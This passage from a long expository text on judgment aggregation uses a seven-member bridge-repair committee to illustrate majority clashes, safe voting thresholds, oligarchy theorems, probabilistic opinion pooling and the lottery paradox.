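A theorem that covers every possible table does not show that clashes are common. In a 2005 article, *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, List calculated how likely they are under various assumptions about the members. For the bridge statements, the simplest assumption is that each member independently holds each of the four permitted combinations with probability 1/4.

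With three members, a clash requires one member who accepts everything, one who accepts only A and one who accepts only B. This happens in six of the 4³ = 64 possible tables, a probability of 9.4%. With seven members the probability is 17.9%. In a very large group, the majority almost certainly rejects C, because each member accepts it with probability 1/4, while A and B each have an even chance of majority acceptance. The probability of a clash therefore approaches 1/4.

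Majority voting on rankings produces inconsistent results less often. If each of three people is equally likely to hold any ranking of three options, the chance of a majority cycle is 12 in 216, or 5.6%, and it rises to about 8.8% in very large groups.

Such figures describe groups whose opinions are random, which is not true of any real committee. With other probabilities, the chance of a clash in a large group is close to 0 or 1, because the majority almost always follows the likelier answer on each issue. If members hold the three views in the bridge table with probabilities 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7, each accepts A with probability 5/7, B with 5/7 and C with 3/7. A clash then becomes almost certain as the group grows.

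Competent members can produce a clash for the same reason. Suppose that the bridge is unsafe and the money is available, and that each member is right about each fact with probability 0.6, independently. A member then accepts C with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The probability of a clash is 29% in a committee of seven and approaches certainty in a large group. If members are right with probability 0.8, they accept C with probability 0.64, and the probability of a clash is 15% for seven members and falls towards zero as more join. The change from one pattern to the other comes at √(1/2), or about 0.71, where a member accepts C with probability 0.5.

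Under a theorem in Dietrich and List's 2026 paper, the chance of a clash between issue-by-issue medians approaches zero as the group grows. The theorem assumes that members are independent and alike in their abilities. It also assumes that, on every issue, each member has a less than even chance of judging the value too high and a less than even chance of judging it too low. On a yes-or-no issue, this means being more likely right than wrong. The example with 0.6 violates this condition, because members who are fairly good at judging A and B are usually wrong about C. Dietrich and List call their assumptions very unrealistic, partly because members often share evidence.

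### Dropping unanimity, and other extensions

Unanimity seems too modest a condition to be worth questioning, but removing it shows how much it contributes. Elchanan Mossel had done this for rankings of three options, and Filmus (2025), in *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity*, extends the analysis to other linked issues. For rankings, the rules that remain are of three kinds:

- The group copies one member.
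- The group reverses all of one member's preferences.
- The group fixes two of its answers in advance so that no cycle can occur.

A rule of the last kind might always put y in last place and decide between x and z by majority. Filmus calls such fixed answers a certificate because they guarantee consistency however the remaining issues are decided. The bridge committee could likewise always reject A and C and vote only on B, which would keep its judgments consistent but mean that it never repairs a bridge.

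Filmus proves that if every rule for two members either copies or transforms one member's answers, or relies on a certificate, then so does every rule for larger groups. It is therefore enough to examine groups of two. Each issue then has only 16 possible yes-or-no rules, so three issues require checking 16³ = 4,096 combinations. Filmus formalised the main results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

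The paper also identifies which rules work when issues are linked only by the number of yeses allowed. If a budget covers at most two of three projects, an issue-by-issue rule stays within it exactly when any three coalitions, each able to pass a different project, share a member. In a committee of seven, requiring five votes per project is enough. If all three projects passed, each would have at most two opponents, so at least one member would have supported all three, which the budget rules out for individual members too. The rule needs no dictator, but it treats yes and no very differently, since passing a project takes five votes and blocking it takes three.

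Szegedy and Xu study issues with three or more possible positions, which could include a neutral one. They show that for totally blocked issues with three positions, checking groups of at most three members is enough to tell whether dictatorship is inevitable.

Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, study judgments about what must be true. They prove a dictatorship result that holds even when every issue comes from a single statement by repeating one operator, "necessarily". The issues are linked through the pattern of possible situations that the operator refers to, which in their main case is a cycle.

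The four seasons give a small example of such a cycle. Suppose the committee judges whether the bridge is passable throughout spring and summer, throughout summer and autumn, throughout autumn and winter, and throughout winter and spring. Anyone who accepts the first and third statements must accept the other two, so accepting those two and rejecting either of the others forms a minimal inconsistent set of three answers, although all four statements concern the same simple fact.

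Nagai and Ono assume unanimity and require the group to treat a statement and its denial alike, a condition stronger than independence. They need the stronger condition because, in the seasons example, a group that accepts a statement only when every member does, and rejects it otherwise, never contradicts itself on the four issues. As with the original bridge statements, dictatorship follows only if accepting and rejecting a statement must meet the same test.

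### Which assumptions the threshold schemes break

Most threshold schemes satisfy independence but not completeness, because they allow a neutral stance. When no member is neutral, rules based on averages, separate shares or fixed numbers of supporters all amount to requiring a large enough majority. Setting different thresholds for different issues, as the calculation from losses suggests, violates systematicity but not independence.

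Giving up completeness does not guarantee consistency. If each row of the bridge committee's table has one vote, the committee contradicts itself even with thresholds of -1/3 and +1/3.

The table applies to groups with an odd number of members, none of them neutral, except that the expert panels and Community Notes use their own scales. "No" means the scheme does not guarantee the condition. Community Notes fails unanimity because a note with fewer than five ratings stays undecided even if every rater found it helpful. It fails monotonicity because extra support from one side can move a note's viewpoint outside the range allowed for publication.

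| Scheme | Independence | Unanimity | Monotonicity | Completeness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, or the median rating | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Average with two thresholds | yes | yes | yes | no | depends on the thresholds |
| Average over members who take a side | yes | yes | yes | no | depends on the thresholds |
| Separate shares of support and opposition | yes | yes | yes | no | depends on the thresholds |
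| Fixed number of supporters (median with added zeros) | yes | yes | yes | no | depends on the number |
| Average with thresholds computed from the whole table | no | yes | no | no | depends on the formula |
| One vote for each alliance, with two thresholds | no | yes | no | no | depends on the thresholds |
| Expert panel, older disagreement test | yes | yes | yes | no | only for links between two answers |
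| Expert panel, newer disagreement test | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Community Notes | no | no | no | no | no |

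## What a neutral stance can and cannot repair

A group that may stay neutral does not have to take a side on every issue, so the dictatorship theorems do not apply to it. It can still contradict itself, depending on the width of its neutral zone. The bridge committee's averages are 3/7 on A (the bridge is unsafe), 3/7 on B (money for the repair is available) and -1/7 on C (the city should repair it this year).

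| Thresholds | A | B | C | The committee's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.1 and +0.1 | positive | positive | negative | contradictory |
| -0.4 and +0.4 | positive | positive | neutral | consistent, but not deductively closed |
| -0.5 and +0.5 | neutral | neutral | neutral | consistent and closed, but empty |

At 0.4 the committee accepts A and B but not C, and at 0.5 none of its stances implies anything about the other statements. Even 0.5 does not guarantee closure, though. If five members accepted all three statements, one accepted only A and one only B, then A and B would average 5/7 and C 3/7. The committee would again accept A and B and stay neutral on C.

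### The lowest safe threshold

Suppose first that every member rates every issue +1 or -1 and that each member's answers are consistent. The answers "A", "B" and "not C" cannot all be right, so no member holds more than two of them. Now give each member one point for each of these answers they hold, and take away one point for each they reject. The highest possible score is 2 - 1 = 1, so the committee's average score is at most 1. That average score equals

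(average of A) + (average of B) - (average of C).

If the committee were positive on A and B and negative on C, with thresholds of -h and +h, the average ratings would be at least h on A and on B and at most -h on C, so the score would be at least 3h. Since the score cannot exceed 1, this contradiction is possible only if h is 1/3 or less.

The same argument works for a minimal inconsistent set of k answers. A member can hold at most k - 1 of them and must reject at least one, so the score is at most k - 2. The group can take all k stances only if k × h ≤ k - 2. The largest set makes the strictest demand, so symmetric thresholds never produce a contradiction if

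h > 1 - 2/z.

No lower threshold prevents contradictions in groups of every size. For example, in a group of nine, three members might accept all three statements, three only A and three only B. The averages are then 1/3, 1/3 and -1/3, so thresholds of exactly -1/3 and +1/3 give a contradiction. A similar example exists for any z, with the group divided into z equal blocks that each reject a different answer in the set.

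The thresholds of -1/3 and +1/3 are therefore slightly too low in general, but they are safe for a committee of seven. In a committee of that size, an average of 1/3 or more requires a lead of at least three votes. Three such leads would total at least nine, but the leads for "A", "B" and "not C" can total at most seven. For the bridge statements, 1/3 fails only in groups whose size is a multiple of three.

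More complicated links require higher thresholds. If the committee also votes on the rule connecting the repair to its two conditions, z rises to 4 and h must exceed 1/2, which requires a majority of more than three quarters. If a budget covers any nine of ten projects but not all ten, z is 10 and h must exceed 0.8. A group can find z by listing its minimal inconsistent sets, but Terzopoulou points out that checking a rule for consistency is computationally hard in general, because the check must account for every such set. A cautious group can use the number of issues in place of z. If there are at least two issues, no minimal inconsistent set can be larger than that number, because a minimal inconsistent set of three or more answers never contains two answers on the same issue.

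A threshold that is safe for every possible table is often stricter than the actual table requires. Suppose four of the seven members accept all three statements and three reject them all. Simple majority would give a consistent result, but every average is 1/7, so with h at 1/3 the committee stays neutral on all three. In *Local Supermajorities*, Cariani (2015) studies two rules that set the threshold partly according to the members' opinions, and characterises them by a condition called block preservation, under which a group accepts any set of answers that a majority of its members accepts. A fixed threshold of 1/3 violates this condition in the example above.

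### Different thresholds for different answers

The safe threshold is a special case of a result about quota rules, which accept an answer if enough members accept it. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) lets every answer have its own quota, including separate quotas for a statement and its denial. In a committee of seven, a quota of four for both always produces a verdict, while a quota of five for both leaves a four-to-three split neutral.

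For a group of n members who all take sides, Dietrich and List prove that a quota rule is consistent exactly when, for every minimal inconsistent set of k answers,

sum of the k quotas > n × (k - 1).

Each member accepts at most k - 1 answers in the set, so the group can supply at most n × (k - 1) acceptances. If the quotas add up to more than that, the answers cannot all meet them. For "A", "B" and "not C" in a committee of seven, the quotas must add up to at least 15. The committee could set a quota of five for each answer, or four for A, four for B and seven for "not C", which would let a simple majority settle the facts but require unanimity to reject the repair.

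With thresholds on the average, the corresponding condition for the bridge statements is

h(A) + h(B) - l(C) > 1,

where h(A) and h(B) are the upper thresholds for A and B, and l(C) is the lower threshold for C. The other two minimal inconsistent sets, such as accepting C and rejecting A, add nothing as long as every upper threshold is above zero and every lower one below it.

A committee that fears overlooking a danger could therefore set h(A) at only 0.1, so that 55% of the members can declare the bridge unsafe. It would then need stricter thresholds elsewhere, such as h(B) = 0.5 and l(C) = -0.5. Applying the thresholds calculated from losses for statement B, h = 5/9 and l = -1/3, to all three statements would also be safe, since 5/9 + 5/9 + 1/3 is more than 1.

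Dietrich and List recover an older result about rankings as a special case. Craven (1971) and Ferejohn and Grether (1974) had shown that pairwise votes among k options never produce a cycle if an option needs the support of more than a share 1 - 1/k of the voters to win a comparison. That is more than two thirds for three options and more than three quarters for four. The longest possible cycle has k comparisons, so z equals k in this case.

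### When members are neutral too

The argument for 1 - 2/z depends on the assumption that a member who does not hold an answer rejects it. A neutral member neither holds nor rejects the answer, which makes a contradiction easier to produce.

| Member | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | -1 |
| 3 | 0 | +1 | -1 |
| **Average** | 2/3 | 2/3 | -2/3 |

Each member holds two of the three clashing answers and is neutral on the third, so each scores 2 instead of 1. The group contradicts itself at any threshold up to 2/3. In general the score can now reach k - 1, so the safe threshold rises to

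h > 1 - 1/z.

For the bridge statements in a committee of seven, this means a lead of five votes instead of three.

Terzopoulou's condition for rules based on leads is essentially the same. The leads required for the answers in a minimal inconsistent set must add up to more than n × (k - 1). Terzopoulou also applies this condition to a statement paired with its denial, where it is stricter than necessary because supporters and opponents cannot both lead. For unlinked issues, any h above zero is safe.

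Neutral members can make a group's stances inconsistent even when a link involves only two answers. Suppose two members accept C but do not rate A, and a third rejects both. C wins by two votes to one, and A loses by one vote to none. Under simple majority, the committee wants to repair a bridge that it considers safe. When everyone votes on everything, any two majorities share a member, but here the two members who accept C do not vote on A.

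These problems come from members who have not drawn the consequences of their own ratings. For example, someone who accepts A and B should also accept C. If every member's answers are deductively closed as well as consistent, the safe threshold returns to 1 - 2/z, even though members may still be neutral. A member who holds k - 1 answers from a minimal inconsistent set must then reject the last one, and so scores k - 2. A member who holds fewer also scores at most k - 2.

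A chair could therefore point out such gaps before the ratings are final. A member with no settled view on C may be glad to fill it in. But the member whose brother owns the repair firm may accept A and B and still have a good reason to abstain on C. To allow such abstentions, the committee needs the higher threshold.

Even if every member's ratings are closed, the group can contradict itself under the alternative average, which divides by the number of members who take a side. Suppose one member accepts only A, another accepts only B and a third rejects only C, and each is neutral on everything else. Each member's ratings are closed because nothing further follows from them. But among those who take a side, A and B each average 1 and C averages -1, so the group contradicts itself even at the highest possible threshold.

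Terzopoulou's opening example has the same weakness. A college board judges whether to sign a contract with farm A, sign one with farm B and offer fresh fruit, which only these farms can supply. Eighty per cent of the board reject farm B and have no other opinion. The rest reject farm A, accept farm B and want the fruit. Among those with an opinion on each question, everyone rejects farm A, four in five reject farm B and everyone wants fruit, so the board would offer fruit but contract with neither farm. Averaging over the whole board, counting no opinion as 0, gives -0.2 for farm A, -0.6 for farm B and +0.2 for fruit. With thresholds of -1/3 and +1/3, the board would reject farm B and leave the other two questions open.

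A rule that requires a fixed share of supporters does not become less safe when members are neutral, since it never distinguished neutral members from opponents. Each member still accepts at most two of the three clashing answers, whatever they do about the third. For the bridge statements, the safe thresholds are:

| What the rule measures | Every member takes sides | Neutral members draw all consequences | Neutral members need not |
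|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all members | above 1/3 | above 1/3 | above 2/3 |
| Average over those taking a side | above 1/3 | none | none |
| Share of all members who accept the answer | above 2/3 | above 2/3 | above 2/3 |

A group that expects many abstentions and cannot check members' ratings for gaps is therefore safer counting supporters than averaging ratings. However, counting supporters treats neutral and opposing ratings alike.

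### Consistent but not closed

Even with a safe threshold, a group can accept A and B without accepting C, which follows from them. If the quota is five of seven members, and five accept A and five accept B, as few as three may accept both, and those three may be the only ones who accept C. With a quota of six, the overlap may be only five, still one short of what C needs. Only a quota of all seven rules out this shortfall.

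Dietrich and List prove this in general. In a group of at least three members who all take sides, a rule with the same majority quota for every answer is deductively closed only if it requires unanimity or if no minimal inconsistent set has more than two answers. Links between two answers, like those between clinical scenarios ordered by severity, do not break deductive closure because the implied answer always has at least as much support as the answer that implies it.

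The bridge committee has other options if it uses different quotas for acceptance and rejection. Dietrich and List's inequalities for closure imply that accepting A, B or C must require all seven members, but the quota for rejection can be any number r, as long as it is the same for all three. This works because if r members reject A, they must also reject C, so the committee rejects both. If everyone accepts A and r members reject C, those r members must reject B, so the committee rejects B too.

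If r is four, a simple majority can reject a statement but only the whole committee can accept one. On the actual ratings, the committee rejects the repair and stays neutral on the danger and the money. These answers are closed, because rejecting C does not determine which of the two conditions fails. If r is one, a single member's rejection is enough to reject a statement, so the rule never leaves an issue neutral.

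*Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy* defines a rule's "undecisiveness" on an issue as the number of possible tables in which the group abstains on that issue. With seven members who each hold one of the four permitted combinations, there are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible tables.

| Votes needed | Neutral on A | Neutral on C | Contradictory | Consistent but not closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to accept, 4 to reject | 0 | 0 | 2,940 | 0 |
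| 5 to accept, 5 to reject | 8,960 | 3,780 | 0 | 2,310 |
| 7 to accept, 7 to reject | 16,128 | 14,196 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 to accept, 4 to reject | 8,064 | 1,155 | 0 | 0 |

Requiring five votes either way removes every contradiction, but in about 14% of the tables the committee fails to accept or reject something that follows from its other answers. Unanimity removes this fault too, but leaves the committee neutral on A in over 98% of tables. The last rule always gives closed answers and is neutral less often than the five-vote rule, but it accepts the danger of the bridge in only 128 tables and rejects it in 8,192. Having fewer neutral stances is not an advantage if the group rejects nearly everything instead.

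### The oligarchy theorems

If a group wants closed answers, treats acceptance and rejection alike, decides issue by issue and treats its members equally, it can use only unanimity for the bridge statements. If it does not treat its members equally, it can instead require agreement within a fixed subgroup, an oligarchy. The group then takes a positive stance if everyone in the subgroup accepts the statement, a negative one if everyone in it rejects the statement, and a neutral one otherwise.

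The first theorem of this kind appeared in Gärdenfors's *A representation theorem for voting with logical consequences* (2006). It allows both the members and the group to abstain, but requires the answers of each to be consistent and logically closed. The group must also accept whatever all members accept, and its answer on each statement must depend only on the members' views of that statement and its denial.

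The main step of the proof needs only three people. Suppose that Ann and Ben together can make the group accept any statement they both accept, and that Ben and Carl can do the same. Suppose also that only Ben accepts that the bridge is unsafe. Ann accepts the unrelated statement that it will rain tomorrow, and Carl rejects it.

- Ann and Ben both accept "the bridge is unsafe or it will rain", Ann because of the rain and Ben because of the bridge. The group must therefore accept it.
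- Ben and Carl both accept "the bridge is unsafe or it will not rain", so the group must accept that as well.
- Together these imply that the bridge is unsafe, so a closed group must accept that too.

Only Ben believes it. Since the group's stance on the bridge cannot depend on anyone's view of the weather, Ben can always bring about this result alone. In a committee of three under majority voting, every pair has the power that Ann and Ben have here, so by the same argument every member would have that power alone. If one member accepted a statement and another rejected it, the committee would then have to do both.

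Repeating the step in any finite group leads to a smallest subgroup whose agreement is enough for the group to accept an answer. Gärdenfors's oligarchy is "weak" because the group may also accept some answers that this subgroup disagrees on. The proof needs a very rich list of issues, which must always include an unrelated statement and its combinations with the others. Gärdenfors's condition makes the list infinite, which he defends as an idealisation of a society's freedom to bring new arguments into a debate.

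*Judgment aggregation without full rationality* (Dietrich and List 2006) removes the need for an infinite list and proves that the group accepts exactly what the subgroup agrees on. It does not assume that the group is consistent, because consistency follows from its other conditions. Its two main theorems make different demands on the rule and on the links. The first requires the group to apply the same test to every answer. The links then need only contain a minimal inconsistent set of three answers and meet the requirement about reversing an even number of answers, and the bridge statements do both. The second requires only that the group decide issue by issue, but the issues must be totally blocked, which means that a chain of implications runs from every answer to every other. The bridge statements fail this condition, so the rule with seven votes to accept and four to reject can escape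 the second theorem.

Allowing a neutral stance does not help with rankings of three or more options, because they are totally blocked. A group that compares options in pairs, and must prefer x to z whenever it prefers x to y and y to z, can do so only through an oligarchy. Dietrich and List give a second example, in which people decide who belongs to a club that must include someone but not everyone. If the group has excluded all candidates but one, closure requires it to admit the last. With three or more candidates, even this modest requirement leaves only oligarchies.

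Dokow and Holzman (2010) independently reached closely related results in *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions*. They show that if the links between issues force dictatorship when the group must decide every issue, they force oligarchy when it may abstain. Allan Gibbard's 1969 theorem about rankings follows as a corollary. Gibbard required only strict preferences to be transitive, a weaker condition than Arrow's, and found oligarchies instead of dictators.

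Finer individual ratings do not solve the problem. *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* studies groups in which members report probabilities and the group answers yes, no or not at all.

This 2023 paper proves that the oligarchy result holds there for exactly the same lists of issues, those that are totally blocked and meet the even-number requirement.

### Deadlock

An oligarchy gives each of its members a veto over both sides of every issue. In a committee that treats members equally, everyone has this veto, so one dissenter among 100 keeps the group neutral. The seven members of the bridge committee disagree on all three statements, so the unanimity rule leaves the committee neutral on all three.

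Allowing members to be neutral makes it harder for the group to reach a verdict. Dietrich and List extend their theorems to members who may leave issues open, as long as their answers are consistent and deductively closed, and find that the same aggregation rules remain possible. Under these rules, a member who has no opinion on the bridge blocks a verdict just as one who thinks it safe does.

A group can also resolve disagreement by accepting more judgments instead of fewer. Fioravanti, Kurata and Stamatis (2026), in *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships*, consider residents who each put a project into one category, while the town may list it under several. If some residents file an urban-greening project under biodiversity and others under climate, the town can use both headings. Under their conditions, each member of a fixed subgroup can add a category alone, and if all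 residents count equally, the town must accept every category that anyone proposes. This works because a project can belong to two categories, but a bridge cannot be both safe and unsafe, so the committee can only resolve the same kind of disagreement by staying neutral.

### Does a group need complete and closed answers?

Gärdenfors calls completeness "a strong and unnatural assumption". If nobody has an opinion on a question, or everyone is indifferent, the group has no reason to pick a side. This argument is persuasive for A and B, which are questions of fact that the committee can leave open until it knows more. It is less persuasive for C, whether to repair the bridge this year. If the committee is still neutral when the year ends, the bridge goes unrepaired, just as if the committee had rejected the repair. A neutral stance on an action therefore needs a default, and whoever chooses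 the default may decide whether the action is taken.

Deductive closure is harder to give up. Dietrich and List describe it as arguably a minimal condition of rationality, since even a group with no stances satisfies it. If a group accepts A and B but not C, which follows from them, others can still infer C. An official who reads that the bridge is unsafe and that the money is available can infer that the city should repair it, and the committee has given no reason against this. If the committee has to justify its decisions, as a court does, such a gap is nearly as awkward as a contradiction.

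However, support can shrink with each step of an argument, as the bridge committee's does from A and B to C. If a conclusion depended on four statements with five supporters each, perhaps no member would accept all four. Closure would then commit the group to a conclusion that nobody holds. The lottery paradox raises a similar doubt about a single person's beliefs. A group that uses "positive" to mean "at least five of us accept this" has no reason to expect its positive stances to be closed, because a conclusion can have fewer supporters than each of its premises.

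The two views are easier to reconcile if the group is clear about whether it is publishing a report of its members' opinions or instructions for the official. A report can leave C neutral without misleading anyone, especially if it adds that C follows from A and B but lacked enough votes. Instructions that leave C neutral would be misleading, because the official will still act on what follows from A and B.

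Gärdenfors instead concludes that if unanimity is the only acceptable rule, members may have to talk until they agree more, and he discusses the hope of some democratic theorists that public debate will produce this agreement. Discussion may well help with the treasurer's figures, but it is less likely to help when members have opposing interests, and a veto gives them little reason to change their positions.

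Dietrich and List conclude that a group that wants to avoid oligarchy should relax closure or, "perhaps better", stop deciding issue by issue. The bridge committee could keep its thresholds of -0.4 and +0.4 and add whatever follows from its stances. Because those thresholds are safe, the additions could never create a contradiction. With the present ratings, the committee would accept C and repair the bridge, although four of its seven members voted against the repair.

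## When averaging respects the links between issues

The theorems on dictatorship and oligarchy concern groups that turn their members' judgments into yes-or-no answers, with or without a neutral option. A group could instead publish its average ratings without applying thresholds. Whether those averages are consistent across linked issues depends on what the ratings mean.

A link permits some sets of ratings and forbids others. Averaging respects the link if every weighted average of permitted sets is also permitted, which means that the permitted sets form a convex region. Coherent probabilities form such a region, but degrees of truth usually do not. Strengths of preference might not be subject to the link at all.

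### Averages of probabilities

Suppose each member gives a probability from 0 to 1 for each statement. The probabilities are coherent if the member could have reached them by dividing a total of 1 among the permitted combinations of answers. The bridge statements permit four combinations. Let w₁ be the probability of "all three", w₂ of "only A", w₃ of "only B" and w₄ of "none". Then:

- the probability of A (the bridge is unsafe) is w₁ + w₂;
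- the probability of B (the money is available) is w₁ + w₃;
- the probability of C (the city should repair the bridge this year) is w₁.

Averaging each of w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₄ over the members gives four numbers that are still at least 0 and still add up to 1. Adding these averages as in the list gives the members' average probabilities for A, B and C, so those probabilities are coherent. The proof works for any list of issues. It also works for weighted averages, as long as each member's weight is the same on every issue.

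If the bridge committee's ratings of +1 and -1 express certainty, its averages of 3/7, 3/7 and -1/7 correspond to probabilities of 5/7, 5/7 and 3/7. One person could hold all of these by assigning 3/7 to "all three" and 2/7 each to "only A" and "only B". The contradiction appears only when the committee rounds 5/7 up to a yes and 3/7 down to a no.

Averaging therefore decides issue by issue, treats members equally, respects unanimity and always gives a coherent result. No rule for yes-or-no answers can do all this once the links are strong enough to force dictatorship.

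### Why only weighted averages work

Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) showed that weighted averages are the only rules of this kind. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) states the theorem for cases with more than two possible combinations and a list of issues that includes every statement one can form from them. The rule must work issue by issue, and if all members hold the same probabilities, the group must adopt them. Lehrer and Wagner (1981) built a theory of consensus on weighted averaging, in which members give weights to one another's opinions and average repeatedly.

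A short argument shows where the averages come from. Take two statements X and Y that cannot both be true. Let x be the list of the members' probabilities for X, and y the list for Y. Each member's probability for "X or Y" is the sum of the other two, and the group's must be as well. If f is the rule the group applies to each statement, then

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y),

where the three f's might at first be different rules. But if every member gives Y a probability of 0, so does the group, and the equation shows that the rules for X and for "X or Y" are the same. Repeating this for other statements leaves a single rule f. The only such rules whose results stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums. Since the group must be certain when everyone is, the weights add up to 1.

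Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, drop the assumption that the list includes every combined statement. A panel may care about a blizzard and a rise in interest rates without caring about "a blizzard or a rise in interest rates", and its members may find the combined statement hard to judge. With fewer statements, other rules can become possible. For A, B and C alone, the committee could take the lowest probability that any member gives each statement, which is the counterpart of accepting a statement only if everyone accepts it. The result would always be coherent.

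Adding statement D, that the bridge is unsafe or the money is available, removes this option. If one member is certain of "only A" and another of "only B", the lowest probabilities are 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for D, which is inconsistent because D requires A or B to be true. With D on the list, only weighted averages remain, because the argument about X and Y applies whenever everyone is certain that A and B are not both true. When the answers are yes or no, adding D leaves only dictatorships. Dietrich and List find that, in general, the conditions that lead to weighted averaging for probabilities lead to dictatorship for yes-or-no judgments and for preferences.

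The connection is easier to see if we treat yes and no as probabilities of 1 and 0. A weighted average of the members' 1s and 0s is guaranteed to be 1 or 0 only if a single member has all the weight.

Requiring each member's weight to be the same on every issue is awkward for a committee of specialists. Suppose an engineer gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, while the treasurer gives 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2. Using the engineer's figure for A, the treasurer's for B and either one's for C gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. These probabilities are incoherent, because C must be at least 0.8 when A and B are both at 0.9. The committee can defer to each expert on their own subject only if it stops averaging C separately.

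Fixed weights can also waste information. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) imagines someone who consults two professors and, suspecting that many professors are eccentric, also asks them whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The paper points out that if a professor gives this a positive probability, that would be a reason to ignore the professor's other answers, but an average with fixed weights cannot take it into account.

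### Geometric pooling

The best-known alternative multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. For each combination of answers, the group raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales these products so that they add up to 1 across all combinations. With two equally weighted members, the product before rescaling is the square root of their two probabilities multiplied together.

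Suppose two members each think that the bridge's condition is independent of the city's finances, so each member's probability for C is the product of their probabilities for A and B. The last two columns give the probability of C after the members learn that the money is available.

| | A | B | C | C given B, pooling first | C given B, updating first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | | 0.9 |
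| Member 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Geometric pool | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The order of averaging and updating matters. If the members average first and then update on the news, the probability of C is 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, but if they update first, it is 0.5. Geometric pooling gives 0.5 in either order. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) gives the general condition for geometric pooling to be unaffected by the order, which is that the weights add up to one.

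The average also makes A and B look related, although neither member thinks they are. If they were independent, C would be 0.25 instead of 0.41. This objection is weaker than it seems, because someone unsure which member to trust would treat good news about the money as evidence that member 1 is right, and so as evidence that the bridge is unsafe. Dietrich and List add that a group has no reason to preserve an accidental agreement about independence.

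Sources disagree on whether geometric pooling does better here. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) suggests that it succeeds where averaging fails, while Dietrich and List count it among the methods that fail. Each view is right in some cases. When A and B are the only questions, geometric pooling always keeps them independent if every member treats them as independent. It can lose this property when the members also consider a further question, such as which firm will win the contract, because it then multiplies probabilities for more than four combinations of answers.

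The main drawback of geometric pooling is the same dependence on further questions. The method does not decide issue by issue, so adding a question about the contractor can change the group's probability that the bridge is unsafe. It also lets any member veto a combination by giving it a probability of 0, since that makes the product 0. In the bridge committee, each of the four combinations gets a probability of 0 from at least one member, so geometric pooling gives no result.

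Dietrich and List conclude that averaging can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a good way to use evidence. They recommend geometric pooling when members share the same information, and multiplication without the fractional powers when each has private information. If two members start at a probability of 1/2 and each reach 0.8 from separate evidence, their combined evidence supports 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, while averaging gives 0.8.

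Averaging does use the evidence well in at least one setting. *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs* (2013) defends it for experts who have learned their probabilities from data. Suppose one engineer has seen 10 bridges of this type, 2 of them unsafe, and another has seen 30 different ones, 18 of them unsafe. Their estimates are 0.2 and 0.6. Pooling the records gives 20 unsafe bridges out of 40, or 0.5, which is the average of the two estimates weighted by the number of bridges each engineer has seen.

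### Thresholds and the lottery paradox

A committee that has to tell an official whether to repair the bridge must turn its probabilities into a yes or no. If it does this by applying thresholds to its averages, its judgments can again be inconsistent, even if it has only one member. Someone who thinks that A and B are independent and each have a probability of 0.7 must give C a probability of 0.49. With a threshold of 1/2, she accepts A and B but rejects C.

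The philosopher Henry Kyburg described the best-known case of this, the *lottery paradox*, in 1961. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing. If that is high enough for belief, a person believes of each ticket that it will lose, but also knows that one will win.

Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, show that the lottery paradox and the discursive dilemma have a common source. They ask for a rule that turns probabilities into beliefs and meets four conditions:

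- It works for all coherent probabilities.
- The resulting beliefs are complete and consistent.
- Whether the person believes a statement depends only on that statement's probability.
- If every probability is already 0 or 1, the beliefs match.

No rule meets all four conditions, except on simple lists of statements. The proof turns any rule that meets them into a voting rule by replacing the probability of each statement with the share of members who accept it. The voting rule would decide issue by issue, respect unanimity, treat members equally and always give complete and consistent answers, but the dictatorship theorem rules out any such voting rule. Possible states of the world play the same part in the probability problem as members do in the voting problem.

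Giving up completeness helps only a little if beliefs must still include whatever follows from them. For the same lists, Dietrich and List prove that a person may then believe only what has a probability of 1. For a group that averages its members' probabilities, this is stricter than unanimity, because every member with any weight must be certain of the statement, not just accept it.

If beliefs need only be consistent, a lower threshold is enough. When the largest minimal inconsistent set has k answers, requiring a probability above (k - 1)/k for belief guarantees consistency. On the scale from -1 to +1, this is the safe threshold of 1 - 2/z, which therefore also holds for graded ratings, provided that each member's ratings are coherent as probabilities. In the lottery, k is a million if everyone takes for granted that one ticket wins. Belief then requires a probability above 0.999999.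 Each ticket's probability of losing is exactly 0.999999, so the person no longer believes that any particular ticket will lose.

A group with many issues may find such thresholds useless. As a compromise, Dietrich and List suggest ruling out only the more blatant contradictions. Believing three statements that clash is worse than believing ten that clash only when all ten are taken together. Requiring a probability above 2/3 prevents every contradiction among three or fewer answers, however many issues there are. For ratings, a threshold just above 1/3 therefore gives some protection even when it is too low to prevent every contradiction.

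The threshold can also vary with the probabilities. In a proposal by Hannes Leitgeb, which Dietrich and List discuss, a person first looks for a "stable" statement, one that would stay more likely than not whatever she learned, unless what she learned contradicted it. The probability of this statement becomes the threshold, and the resulting beliefs are always consistent and closed. If the combination "all three" has a probability of 0.75, it is stable, and the person accepts A, B and C. With the committee's averages, "all three" has a probability of only 3/7, so it is not stable. The only stable statement is D, which has a probability of 1, so the committee would stay neutral on A, B and C.

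### Degrees of truth

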